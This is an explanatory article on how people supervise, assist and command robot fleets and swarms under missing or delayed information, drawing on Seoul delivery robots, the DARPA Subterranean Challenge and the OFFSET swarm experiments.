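# Human roles in distributed autonomous systems: deciding with missing information and machine-learned estimates

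## Who decides what, and what each person cannot see

A distributed autonomous system consists of machines that act partly on their own and the people who direct or help them, spread over several places. Examples include robotaxi fleets, delivery drones, Mars rovers, air defence batteries and software agents working for several people at once. The links between machines and people can be slow, carry little data or fail, so nobody has all the information when a decision is due. Machine-learning models increasingly fill in missing information by recognising objects, predicting positions and summarising reports, and somebody then has to decide how far to rely on the results.

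In Seoul's Nonhyeon-dong neighbourhood, more than 20 robots deliver groceries from a shop owned by the delivery platform Baemin. According to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. The company attributes this to a change in its monitoring system. Operators used to have to watch every robot continuously, but now they receive a specific task only when a robot needs help.

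The 99.2 per cent figure comes from the company and measures the share of distance travelled without human help, not the share of journeys, as the headline suggests. A robot that needs a person's help for ten metres of a two-kilometre trip scores 99.5 per cent on that trip, though it might never have arrived without that help.

### The roles

The operator in Seoul is a supervisor, a person who oversees one or more machines and can redirect them but does not steer them continuously. This arrangement suits slow links because the machine does its own steering and braking, so delayed messages limit how often the supervisor can give orders but do not make the robot swerve. When a robot requests help, the same operator becomes a remote assistant, a person who answers a vehicle's queries from elsewhere. Larger systems divide the work further.

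| Role | Typically sees | May decide | Typically cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Summaries and reports from others | Goals, acceptable risk, when to stop | The detail behind a summary |
| Planner | Maps, forecasts, lists of available people and machines | Who goes where, and in what order | What has changed since the plan |
| Supervisor | Status of several machines, video from a few | Whether to redirect, pause or recall a machine | Machines not on the screen just then |
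| Remote assistant | One vehicle's cameras and sensor data | The answer to its question; at some companies, its movements | What happened before the call |
| Field crew | The machine itself and the ground around it | Loading, repairs, whether it is fit to go out | The other machines and the wider plan |
| Bystanders and emergency workers | The street, and what the machine does in it | Their own conduct; for emergency workers, often the scene as well | What the machine will do next, and whom to call |

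Few organisations separate these roles so neatly. The review article *Human-Agent Collectives* describes an imagined disaster response in which authority shifts between people and software during the day. Responders receive a first plan and can accept it, add waypoints or object that it leaves out something important. Software then replans until they agree. A team of drones may start with orders not to disturb anyone until it has photographed a whole area, then request help with a manoeuvre in a tight space. As the operation grows to hundreds of people, the coordinators leave more of the allocation to software, and take it back when the software's estimates are wrong, for example about how tired the responders are.

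Regulators want roles to be defined more firmly. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Pilot Institute's *part 108 explained* lists a company responsible for the drones, an operations supervisor with final authority over their safe operation, and a flight coordinator. Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* calls the coordinator's role tactical oversight. The "operations supervisor" is closer to a commander in the table above. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

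Companies have disagreed most about how much a remote assistant should do. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, found that some firms offered remote driving as a service while others rejected it as inherently unsafe. Nissan chose a middle option, in which call-centre staff drew a path around the obstacle on a screen and then returned control to the car. Having a remote assistant at all is easier to justify. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a construction site where a contractor directs traffic with hand signals, which a person understands easily but an automated car may not.

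Field crews get less attention, though the robots depend on them to make deliveries. *CostNav* (2025) reproduces a delivery company's account of its own operations, in which employees clean, maintain and test the robots every morning and shop staff load them through the day. At one of the two Seoul sites in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a robot company's employee had to transfer the food to an outdoor robot for the last leg.

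Some people never chose a role but happen to share a space with a robot. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) calls them "incidentally copresent persons". *Walking with Robots* (2026) observes that companies and others portray public robots as needing no support from such people. It would be unwise to count on their support anyway. In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), researchers put a robot that displayed its uncertainty in front of commuters. For much of the time, most of them walked past without noticing it, though a sound cue drew more glances.

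Bystanders also see what these systems do without seeing why. A runner in Chicago filmed delivery robots clogging the pavement, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) gives the company's explanation that an error had made several robots reroute at once. The stakes are higher for emergency workers. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator found a pattern of autonomous cars getting in emergency workers' way and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. A police officer can order a human driver to break a traffic rule, but if the car is empty, the order may have to go through a remote assistant who cannot see why the officer gave it.

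### Three kinds of missing information

Some facts are missing because no sensor captured them, as when a pedestrian steps behind a parked van and out of every camera's line of sight. A remote assistant misses even more, because a video feed conveys little of the road feel a driver gets through the seat or the shifts in view that help a driver judge depth. Asking the machine for more data doesn't help in these cases, so somebody has to move the camera or go and look.

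Other facts have been sensed, but the machine or colleague that has them has not sent them to the person who needs them. That person can get them by asking. Limited bandwidth makes this gap routine, because a vehicle that cannot transmit everything must send a selection, such as one camera feed instead of six, or the words "perception error" instead of the scene that caused it.

The remaining kind of missing information was sent but is out of date. Latency is the time a message takes to travel between machine and person, and Mutzenich and colleagues cite an industry figure that latency above 50 milliseconds makes the picture too old for useful interaction. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 centimetres in that time. The limit matters for live steering, but someone answering a question about a parked car can tolerate a much longer delay. Information can also go out of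 date over days, as when roadworks begin after a map is drawn, so the Seoul company updates its maps from what the robots record on their daily rounds.

Out-of-date information is probably the most dangerous of the three, because people may not notice that anything is missing. An operator can tell that a camera has failed when its picture goes black, but may mistake a frozen picture of a street for a live one.

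### Situation awareness, alone and in a team

Even complete and current data would not be enough for situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means and projection of what is likely to happen next. If a crowd is standing in the road, perception is noticing the people, comprehension is working out why they are there, and projection is judging whether they are about to move. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that the reason matters, because a driver might edge slowly through a crowd that is merely in the way, but not through one that has gathered around a casualty.

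A remote assistant needs time to understand a scene because they start with none of the context that a driver builds up along the way. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators needed about 29 seconds to grasp the situation when the request for help specified a failed plan, such as a route over ground that was too bumpy. When the request gave no cause, they needed 162 seconds on average. Some of that difference may come from the problems themselves, since a fault that software cannot label is likely to be more unusual. Still, even 29 seconds is a long time in traffic. The operator in the Seoul arrangement can cover 20 robots because they no longer watch every one, but they also start each call without context and need time to catch up.

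A team can also fail when its members together have all the facts needed to predict a crash, but no one member has them all. For example, a mechanic might know that a robot's brakes are weak in the wet, a planner that the robot's route includes a steep ramp, and a supervisor that it has started to rain.

Even competent team members see only part of the situation. In Endsley's account of teams, each member follows the elements that their responsibilities require, so a mechanic has no reason to study the route. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) start from this account in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*. Telling everyone everything is not a realistic solution. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* relays the argument that people in large, dispersed teams can hold only partial views, so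 the real task is coordinating them. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, likewise concludes that members need compatible rather than identical knowledge.

The right fact must therefore reach the right person. Josten gives the example of the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal, in which poor communication between the bridge and the ship's combat information centre contributed to the destroyer's failure to give way. Josten also cites research in which the rate of successful handoffs of critical information correlated strongly with situation awareness and mission success, though a good team may simply do well at all three. Humr and colleagues stress that people can also draw contradictory conclusions from the same information. For example, a mechanic may take "brakes a bit soft" to mean "book a service", while a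 supervisor looking at the ramp may take it to mean "stop now".

### Four responses to a gap

Somebody who lacks a fact can wait, ask, use a fixed rule or act on an estimate.

Waiting is safe only where the vehicle can safely stand still, and a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Asking brings in a person who may have the missing information. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a shuttle service in Bryan, Texas, where the vehicle stopped for a person or object in the road and a remote worker authorised the restart. Asking requires an available worker, a working link and time. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before impact, far too late to ask a remote worker for help.

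A fixed rule needs no fresh information. The usual rule for driverless cars is to stop safely when the software cannot handle a situation, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. The rule's weakness is that whoever wrote it had to guess the circumstances in which it would apply, and industry professionals disagree about whether a car should stop when that blocks a road.

The last option is to act on an estimate. A model trained on past data fills in the missing observation or message (research papers call this imputation), and the machine or person acts as if the estimate were true or nearly true.

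### What an estimate is worth

An invented example puts numbers on the choice. A supervisor has a robot waiting at a stream, and from experience 7 in 10 such crossings are safe. Crossing gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 30 if it is not. Waiting gives 0. With no further information, crossing has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

so the supervisor should wait, even though the crossing is probably safe. With these stakes, crossing pays only when the probability of safety is above 75 per cent.

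Now suppose a field worker at the bank can send a truthful report. With the report, the robot crosses in the 70 per cent of cases where it is safe and stays where it is in the rest, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The best choice without the report was worth 0, so the report is worth 7 points.

If nobody is at the bank, a model might estimate the answer from the robot's camera. Say it is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the crossing is safe and when it is not. The robot then crosses safely in 63 cases out of 100 and comes to grief in 3, which gives

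0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 30 = 5.4

The estimate gives the supervisor most of the benefit of knowing the truth, falling short by 1.6 points. If getting the report would lose more than that through delay or somebody's time, the supervisor does better to follow the model.

If the model's accuracy is *a*, again equal in both states, the expected value of following it is 7*a* − 9(1 − *a*), or 16*a* − 9. This is zero at *a* = 9/16, about 56 per cent, and below that the supervisor should ignore the model and wait. The threshold depends on the stakes, and would rise to about 81 per cent if an unsafe crossing lost 100 points instead of 30.

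A supervisor needs to know how accurate the model is in the conditions at this stream today, which can differ from its overall accuracy. If one stream in nine is muddy, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time in clear water and 50 per cent in muddy water is right 90 per cent of the time overall. At a muddy stream, with the same 7-in-10 odds of safety, following the model loses a point on average, while waiting loses nothing. A supervisor who follows it there shows over-reliance, which means following a machine's output more than its accuracy in that situation warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. The opposite mistake loses more points in this example, because a supervisor who distrusts the model in clear water gives up an average of 6.2 points at each clear stream.

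Whether the supervisor relied too much on an estimate depends on how reliable the estimate was, not on whether the robot got across. A supervisor who follows a reliable estimate in clear water and loses the robot has had bad luck. Following an estimate that is no better than a coin toss in muddy water is over-reliance even if the robot gets across, and the success may well encourage the supervisor to do it again. To tell the two cases apart beforehand, the supervisor has to know whether the water is muddy, and the robot may never have sent that information.

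## One supervisor and a robot team underground: the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

A robot that turns a few corners in a mine can lose its radio link, and its supervisor then has to plan without hearing from it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its Subterranean Challenge around this problem. The contest ran for three years and ended in September 2021 with a final in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. One team published a log of its run detailed enough that a reader can look up a single fire extinguisher and learn which robot passed it, whether a picture of it reached the supervisor and what the supervisor did with that picture.

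### The rules

For the final, DARPA built a course of tunnels, caves and mock city infrastructure that no team had seen, and placed 40 objects in it. These were of ten kinds that might matter in a rescue, including mannequins standing in for survivors, mobile phones, backpacks, helmets and gas. A small crew prepared the robots at the entrance, but only one person, the supervisor, could manage them once the 60-minute run began. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) explains that a report earned a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position.

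DARPA also limited the number of reports to discourage guessing. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit for the final as 45, while *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives it as 40. Either limit left little room for error, whereas the earlier rounds had allowed 40 reports for 20 objects.

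Rock blocks radio signals, so teams brought their own networks underground. Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues (2022) explain in *CERBERUS* that the team that later won the final used walking robots that dropped relays behind them and a rover that carried in an antenna on the end of an optical fibre.

The detailed log comes from MARBLE, a team led by the University of Colorado Boulder, which scored 18 points and finished third behind two teams tied on 23. It sent in two four-legged robots to explore and two wheeled robots that could each drop six relays. The team used only four robots so that one supervisor could keep track of them all.

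### From a camera to a point

Twelve minutes into the run, MARBLE scored a point for a mannequin that one of the legged robots had found in the urban part of the course. Biggie and colleagues describe the steps involved in scoring such a point.

The robot carried cameras and lights, and a small neural network searched the images for objects it could recognise. The team had trained the network on about 112,000 images, roughly half of them from a university courtyard at night. The network drew a box around each object it recognised in an image. Software then located the object by looking up the distance to that spot in a 3D map, which the robot was building with a laser scanner.

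A single image is weak evidence, because a shadow can briefly look like a rope. A tracker therefore grouped detections of the same kind that lay within 5 metres of each other, waited until it had between five and ten, and took their median position. The robot prepared a report only after that, containing the kind of object, its position and a compressed picture.

Every second, each robot broadcast its own list of object reports along with those it had received from other robots, so a report could reach the entrance through a robot that had never been near the reported object. Reports took priority over maps and pictures. A robot without a link kept exploring, but it turned back once it had three unsent reports or had held one for five minutes.

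The report appeared on the supervisor's screen at the entrance. The supervisor compared the picture with the label and could correct the object's type or position before sending the result to DARPA's server, which immediately replied whether it had scored. The mannequin's reported position was off by 62 centimetres.

By then, the robot had reduced several seconds of video to one picture, a label and a set of coordinates. This makes a report quick to send and check, but a supervisor who doubts the picture cannot see what the camera recorded a moment earlier unless the robot sends more data.

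### Missed objects and false alarms

A detector gives each possible object a score, and its designers choose how high the score must be to count as a detection. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more objects. Robinson and colleagues, who include members of the Australian team CSIRO Data61, explain that detectors do worse in places unlike those they trained on, so teams had to accept many false alarms to avoid missing too many objects.

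MARBLE's air vent detector is an example of poor performance in a new place. The vent in its training images stood in a frame with white sides, which is probably why the detector mistook many white walls for vents in the final and failed to recognise any real ones. A different threshold would not have solved this, since the detector had learned the wrong thing.

Because reports were capped, every false alarm a team submitted left one fewer report for a real object. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector on a strict setting finds 20 of the 40 objects and raises 5 false alarms, while on a loose setting it finds 32 and raises 100 false alarms. If the cap is 45 and nobody checks the reports, the strict setting is better. The team can send all 25 reports and score 20, whereas 45 reports drawn at random from the 132 on the loose setting would score about 11. Software could do better by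 sending the most confident reports first, but many of the 12 extra objects would still be among the low-confidence reports.

A supervisor who recognises every false alarm can score all 32, but checking 132 reports at 20 seconds each takes 44 of the 60 minutes. CSIRO kept the threshold low and had a tracker on each robot merge and discard detections before sending anything. If tracking cut the 100 false alarms in this invented example to 40, checking the remaining 72 reports would take 24 minutes.

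MARBLE's tracker filtered detections heavily, so its supervisor received only 21 reports of objects recognised by sight. Of these, 10 were false alarms and 11 were right, though 5 of the correct reports repeated objects the team had already scored. One person can easily check that many reports in an hour. However, the robots failed to report five objects that the supervisor spotted on video, so the system as a whole was still missing a lot.

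The more an attempt could score later, the surer a supervisor should be before using it on a doubtful report. With half an hour to go and few attempts left, a saved attempt may be worth most of a point. In the last minute it is worth nothing, so the supervisor should send any report that might be right. MARBLE used 34 attempts and had at least six left at the end, because it was limited by its supervisor's attention rather than by the number of reports it could send.

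### Where MARBLE's 40 objects went

| What happened | Objects |
|---|---|
| No robot came near | 15 |
| Scored from a robot's own report | 11 |
| Scored after the supervisor corrected the position | 2 |
| Scored from video that the supervisor watched | 5 |
| Reported, but more than 5 metres off | 1 |
| Not reported, though evidence had reached the supervisor | 3 |
| Not reported, with no usable evidence sent | 3 |

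The robots came near 25 of the 40 objects, and the team reported 19 of these and scored 18. Of the 22 objects that did not score, 15 were ones the robots never came near, so there was nothing for anyone to interpret. Low or narrow passages, slippery rock and downward stairs kept the robots out of about half the course.

The 11 points from robots' own reports overstate how much the robots did alone. Four came from a robot that could not plan a route through thick fog, so the supervisor spent ten minutes driving it through by remote control. The robots reached, identified and located the other seven objects by themselves, and the supervisor only approved the reports. The drive through the fog led to six points in all, including two for objects that the supervisor spotted on video. An earlier four-minute drive through a narrow cave passage led to two more points.

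The team added the video during the final, after noticing spare capacity in its network. The legged robots sent one compressed picture a second, and the supervisor spotted five objects in these pictures that the detector had missed, even though the detector had full-resolution images and could process 40 a second. Biggie and colleagues also give seven as the number scored from video, but their object-by-object list supports five. Other robots later reported one of the five correctly, so video added at most four points. Without those four, MARBLE would have finished behind the fourth-placed team, which scored 17.

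The two corrected reports concerned a phone and a flashing cube, which the robots detected by their radio signals. A signal shows that an object is near but not where it is, so the robot reported its own position as the object's. This position was often too far off, and all 11 of MARBLE's reports that failed on position were for phones, cubes or gas. For the corrected cube, one robot's report was 10.7 metres off and another's was 9.4. The supervisor used these two failed positions to estimate the cube's location to within 1.8 metres.

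The same method failed for a cube at the top of a steep slope. Only one robot had reported the cube, with an error of 8 metres, and the supervisor's two corrections were off by 12 and 20 metres. Correcting a single bad reading is close to guessing, because the person has no second reading, from a robot that approached from a different place, to combine it with.

Three objects went unreported although the supervisor had the evidence:

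- A robot stopped for 33 seconds under a vent and sent a series of pictures of it while the supervisor was attending to other robots. The base station stored the pictures, and nobody looked at them during the run.
- Pictures of a helmet in the cave section also arrived and stayed unread.
- About seven minutes before the end, a robot reported another vent and sent a picture. The supervisor never noticed the report, which Biggie and colleagues put down to workload and a poorly designed alert.

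The last of the three came just after the busiest part of the run. In the preceding seven and a half minutes, the supervisor had sent DARPA 13 reports, more than a third of the total, and had briefly steered a robot. Asking the robots for more data would not have helped with any of the three, since the pictures were already on the supervisor's computer.

The other three cases, grouped under the label "no usable evidence sent", differ from one another. A robot passed about a metre from a gas source without detecting it. Another robot's right-hand camera captured a fire extinguisher while the robot was out of radio contact, but in too few frames to trigger a report. Two robots saw the third object, a vent, but failed to recognise it. The supervisor did receive a false vent report from close by, but rejected it because the picture showed no vent.

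That false report would have scored because it was 3.9 metres from the vent's position in DARPA's file, although that position seems to be off by about 2 metres. The unnoticed vent report would have scored too, even though the detector had mistaken a bucket for the vent, because the real vent was just above the bucket. DARPA's server checked only the label and the position, so a mistaken detection could score by luck. Rejecting a report whose picture shows no vent is still the right policy while attempts are scarce.

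The supervisor spent 18 of the 60 minutes in total driving robots, one at a time, while nobody was watching the other three closely. That was probably a good use of the time, since the drives led to eight points and the overlooked evidence lost the team three. A better alert might have saved at least one of those three without reducing the driving time.

### Robots with and without a directing supervisor

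Robinson and colleagues, from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University, compared how robots did with and without a supervisor directing them. They ran 12 half-hour missions outdoors in Brisbane, mostly with three robots at a time, and placed 16 objects in each course. Each of the two supervisors, experts with about 100 earlier runs each, first directed a team through a course, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves.

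The supervisors rarely drove the robots. They marked a region as important or set a task, and the robots worked out among themselves which one was best placed to do it. The robots spent 70 per cent of mission time in this mode.

The directed teams found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots left to explore alone found 81. The lists for the separate missions give these scores out of 16:

| Course and supervisor | Directed | Robots alone |
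|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first supervisor | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second supervisor | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first supervisor | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second supervisor | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first supervisor | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second supervisor | 16 | 16 |

The right-hand column adds up to 79. The published total of 81 appears to include two objects that the supervisor confirmed only after time ran out on one mission.

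Most of the gap comes from one pair of missions. On the second course, an added obstacle left a narrow opening, and the undirected robots failed to explore much of the area beyond it. They found 7 objects, while the directed team found 14. Without that pair, the scores are 76 and 72 out of 80. Directing the robots made little difference on most courses but helped a lot when they got stuck, much as it did in MARBLE's fog. Six pairs of missions and two people are too few to say how often that would happen elsewhere.

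Directing also slowed down the reports. Supervisors who were directing took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, against 1 minute 8 seconds when they only watched. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, against 31 seconds. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the supervisor looked at the report ten minutes later and submitted it almost 14 minutes into the run. The contest gave the same point for late and early reports, but for a real casualty, such a delay could cancel out the benefit of a quick find.

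A person confirmed the detections in both conditions, so the experiment tested whether directing the robots adds anything when somebody is already checking their reports, not how robots perform without people. When the robots explored alone, the supervisor could only accept or reject a report, not correct a wrong label or position, which may have lowered the score by a few points.

The researchers also placed the radio relays in advance because the robots could not decide where to drop them. This removed a task that a supervisor would normally do and a problem that the robots would have faced without one.

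The order of the runs matters most for the reporting times. The directed run always came first, so by the second run the supervisor had already seen the same objects in the same places. The supervisor may have reviewed faster partly because they recognized the objects, rather than because they had less to do. The researchers also had not asked anyone to review quickly.

Robinson and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for how much the supervisors steered robots by hand. One passage gives an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds, or 7.6 per cent of mission time, though that is 6.8 per cent of half an hour. Another gives 1.25 per cent. The smaller figure may be a share of the robots' combined time, but with three robots that share would be about 2.3 per cent. It is safest to conclude only that hand steering took up a small part of the missions.

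After watching the robots work alone, both supervisors said they had underestimated them, and one concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. A supervisor recalled an earlier cave run in which the team had distrusted the software, taken control and damaged robots by rolling them over. Trusting the robots more makes sense on open ground, but it would have been over-reliance at the narrow opening on the second course.

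The robots gave supervisors little help in judging when to step in. One supervisor said there was no alert for a motor fault, so the only way to discover one was to check on the robot and see that it had not moved.

### Several supervisors with short-range radios

In DARPA's contest, one supervisor sat at a fixed base, and the network grew outwards from there. In a real search, several supervisors might follow the robots in, with only short-range radios. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a coordination system for this situation.

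Each supervisor has a team of robots, which explore separately and meet at agreed places and times to exchange maps. The software schedules these meetings so that everything a robot maps reaches its supervisor within a set time, such as two minutes. The supervisor's map is still out of date, but by no more than that limit.

Some jobs, such as watching live video from a robot or driving it, need a continuous link to the supervisor. For these, other robots leave the search and line up as relays between the supervisor and the robot, then rejoin the search when the job is done. Meanwhile, the rest of the team keeps exploring.

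Tian and colleagues allow seven kinds of request. A supervisor can set the limit on delay, mark regions to explore first or avoid, ask to move to a new position, or ask for a live link to a robot. A robot can ask a supervisor to confirm something, such as a detected object, or to help it directly. The seventh kind of request limits how long two teams may go without exchanging information.

Scheduled meetings also help robots detect when a partner may be lost. If a robot fails to turn up, its partner waits for a fixed time, 30 or 60 seconds in one simulation, then treats it as lost and reorganises the remaining meetings. A similar signal could have helped the CSIRO supervisor who had to discover motor faults by looking.

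In a hardware test, two supervisors and four robots mapped an office floor in about 42 minutes. New information took at most 287 seconds to reach a supervisor, within the 300-second limit. When one supervisor asked for a live link so that a robot could push open a door, the software took 3 seconds to choose a formation and the robots took another 27 seconds to get into place.

The case for more than one supervisor comes from a simulated underground site, where two supervisors with four robots each finished the map in 31 minutes, while one supervisor with eight robots took 44. When the researchers removed the scheduled exchanges of information between the two teams, the share of the site that both teams explored rose from 27 to 84 per cent, and the search took 41 minutes.

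More frequent exchanges did not always help. In a smaller simulation where two teams had to exchange maps at least every 240 seconds, 72 per cent of the area was explored by both, compared with 41 per cent when the limit was 300 seconds. Tian and colleagues explain that the teams met before they had finished the areas nearest to them, so they had less to share.

These tests measured maps, delays and distances, and the software largely does not use information about what the objects in a scene are. The software would get a picture of a helmet to a supervisor within a known time, but MARBLE's supervisor already had such a picture and no time to look at it. A second person could have reviewed the stored pictures while the first drove the robot through the fog, but DARPA's rules did not allow a second person.

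## A command team for a robot swarm: DARPA's OFFSET field experiments

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme ran in the same years as the Subterranean Challenge, but it let teams divide the work instead of limiting each to one supervisor. It tested whether one person could direct 150 or more small drones and ground robots in a city. DARPA paid two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, to build complete swarms. By the end, one member of the Northrop team was giving orders to 174 robots, but about a dozen other people had to keep them working.

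### The mock town

The last field experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on an army training site with about 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a biological weapon in the town, and the swarm had to scout the streets, get past the defences and seize the main targets. The organisers put up nearly 2,000 printed codes to stand for people, bombs, clues and building names. Some codes had a Bluetooth beacon, so a mock bomb could disable a robot that got too close.

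With the printed codes, people didn't have to identify what the robots found. Underground, a supervisor had to check whether a dark shape in a picture was a helmet, but software can read a code and look up what it stands for. In one run, 100 robots found about 600 codes in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds, and nobody could have checked pictures at that rate. OFFSET is therefore better evidence about how people direct a swarm than about how they judge what it has found.

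### Five roles

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Northrop team settled on five roles over several field experiments. Each role covered about as much as one person could handle.

| Role | Job | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets goals, makes the plan and changes it | A map of the town, a list of messages and the operator's reports |
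| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into orders for groups of robots | The same map, with the progress of each order |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and fixes faults remotely | Logs, video and component status from single robots |
| Field operations officer | Runs launches, recovery, repairs and safety | The field crew and the commander |
| Field support | Places, collects and prepares the robots | The robots themselves |

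For one run, the operator drew a plan on the map to survey the town from the air and then send ground robots north. Three fixed-wing aircraft would scan the whole site, quadcopters would search three smaller areas a minute later, and ground robots would set off after another minute. The plan took nine commands and 14 sketched points, lines and areas.

Software split each command into jobs and auctioned them to the robots, whose bids reflected their distance from the job, their battery and their condition. The software chose the winning bids, so neither the commander nor the operator had to decide which robot went where.

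As the robots moved, they broadcast their positions, their condition and the codes they had read. The operator told the commander what mattered and recommended what to do next. When a robot misbehaved, the operator could ask the health engineer to investigate or take charge of it.

### What the commander could miss

The commander, operator and engineer worked from a roof at the southern end of the town. Buildings blocked much of their view, so the commander relied on the map and the operator. Important messages stayed marked as unread until the commander acknowledged them. The same safeguard might have kept MARBLE's supervisor from overlooking a report during the underground mission.

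The map also showed how old its information was. Places that no camera had covered appeared dark brown, and places just covered appeared in full colour, which faded to magenta over 20 minutes. This is a good way to keep old information from looking current. In one run, the commander used the colours to see where coverage was poor and changed the plan.

However, the colours were estimates. The software worked out what each camera should have seen by tracing lines from the camera through a 3D model of the town. The model lacked some of the real trees, so the map could show a spot as seen when a tree had hidden it. The commander would have had no way to tell such a spot from one that a camera had actually seen.

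A robot's icon could be ambiguous too. It turned orange if a mock enemy had knocked the robot out, but also if the software had received nothing from it for seven seconds. The commander could not tell from the colour alone whether the robot was out of action or just out of contact behind a wall.

The most useful information the commander could lack was probably the reason a task failed. Most failed tasks came from robots that misjudged their own position or could not find a way through the town. A commander who knows only that an order failed may send more robots to try again, but will change the plan after learning that the robots cannot steer precisely enough to get through a door. The Northrop team learned that its ground robots had this limitation and mostly kept to scouting. Taranta and colleagues left a user study for later, so there is no measurement of how often the commander's picture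 of the situation was wrong.

### How many robots can one person serve?

Researchers often estimate this with a figure called fan-out, which depends on how long a robot runs acceptably unattended (neglect time) and how long one intervention takes (interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can run unattended for 9 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, the operator can serve nine other robots while the first one runs, so the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. This falls within the range of 8 to 12 robots that one person could command in earlier research cited by Taranta and colleagues. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) caution in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit depends on the task, the controls and the robots.

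The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If the two times instead vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution), then on average a robot waits about two minutes for the operator, and only about 7.5 of the ten are running instead of 9.

Operators also need time to regain awareness, which is easy to forget. If it takes half a minute to work out what a robot was doing, each intervention takes 1.5 minutes instead of one, and the fan-out falls to 7. Robots that fail together are a bigger problem. If a network fault stops all ten at once and each needs a minute of help, the last one waits nine minutes.

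A fan-out of 10 is far below 150, and group commands make up the difference. If a one-minute command sets 20 robots to work, it takes three seconds of the operator's time per robot, and the fan-out becomes 9 ÷ 0.05 + 1 = 181. The fan-out stays this high only if very few robots need individual help. If one robot in 20 also needs a minute of the operator's time with each command, the average doubles to six seconds per robot and the fan-out drops to 91.

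At Fort Campbell, the health engineer and the field crew gave much of this individual help, and the formula does not count their time. The Northrop team had four people in the main roles, eight or nine in field support and a network engineer from a supplier. That comes to 12 or 13 robots per person, although some of the crew were safety spotters for the experiment.

### One commander and about 100 vehicles

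On the Raytheon BBN team, one person was both commander and operator, and wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander sent orders to a program called the dispatcher, which relayed them to the vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Oregon State University reported that Julie Adams, a computer scientist on the team, compared the job to that of a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

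Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied two commanders over 12 shifts at Fort Campbell. Both were developers who had worked on the system since 2017, so the study doesn't show whether a newly trained soldier or firefighter could do the same.

The commanders wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software used these readings and the noise level to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

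Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, reached the overload range, but overload was more common at some times. On 16 November, a commander had to get as many vehicles moving as possible in front of visitors. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. This was partly because the commander stepped in early to clear traffic jams that they would normally have left the vehicles to resolve.

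The two most extreme moments of that shift came while the commander was checking on individual vehicles. The estimate peaked at 70 as the commander tried to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their jobs or been knocked out. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. The display was built around groups and apparently did not make these facts easy to find.

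The sensors may have exaggerated that long overload. They indicated heavy physical work while the commander was barely moving, which Adams and colleagues attributed to stress and fatigue. The commander rated their own workload at the time as 39 out of 100, slightly below their average for the shift.

The measurements could also miss overload. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different supervision task. Frantic searching on the display would therefore not have raised the visual part of the estimate, although one commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing, so the researchers replaced most of its readings with random values around the average. The 3.1 per cent is best treated as a rough figure.

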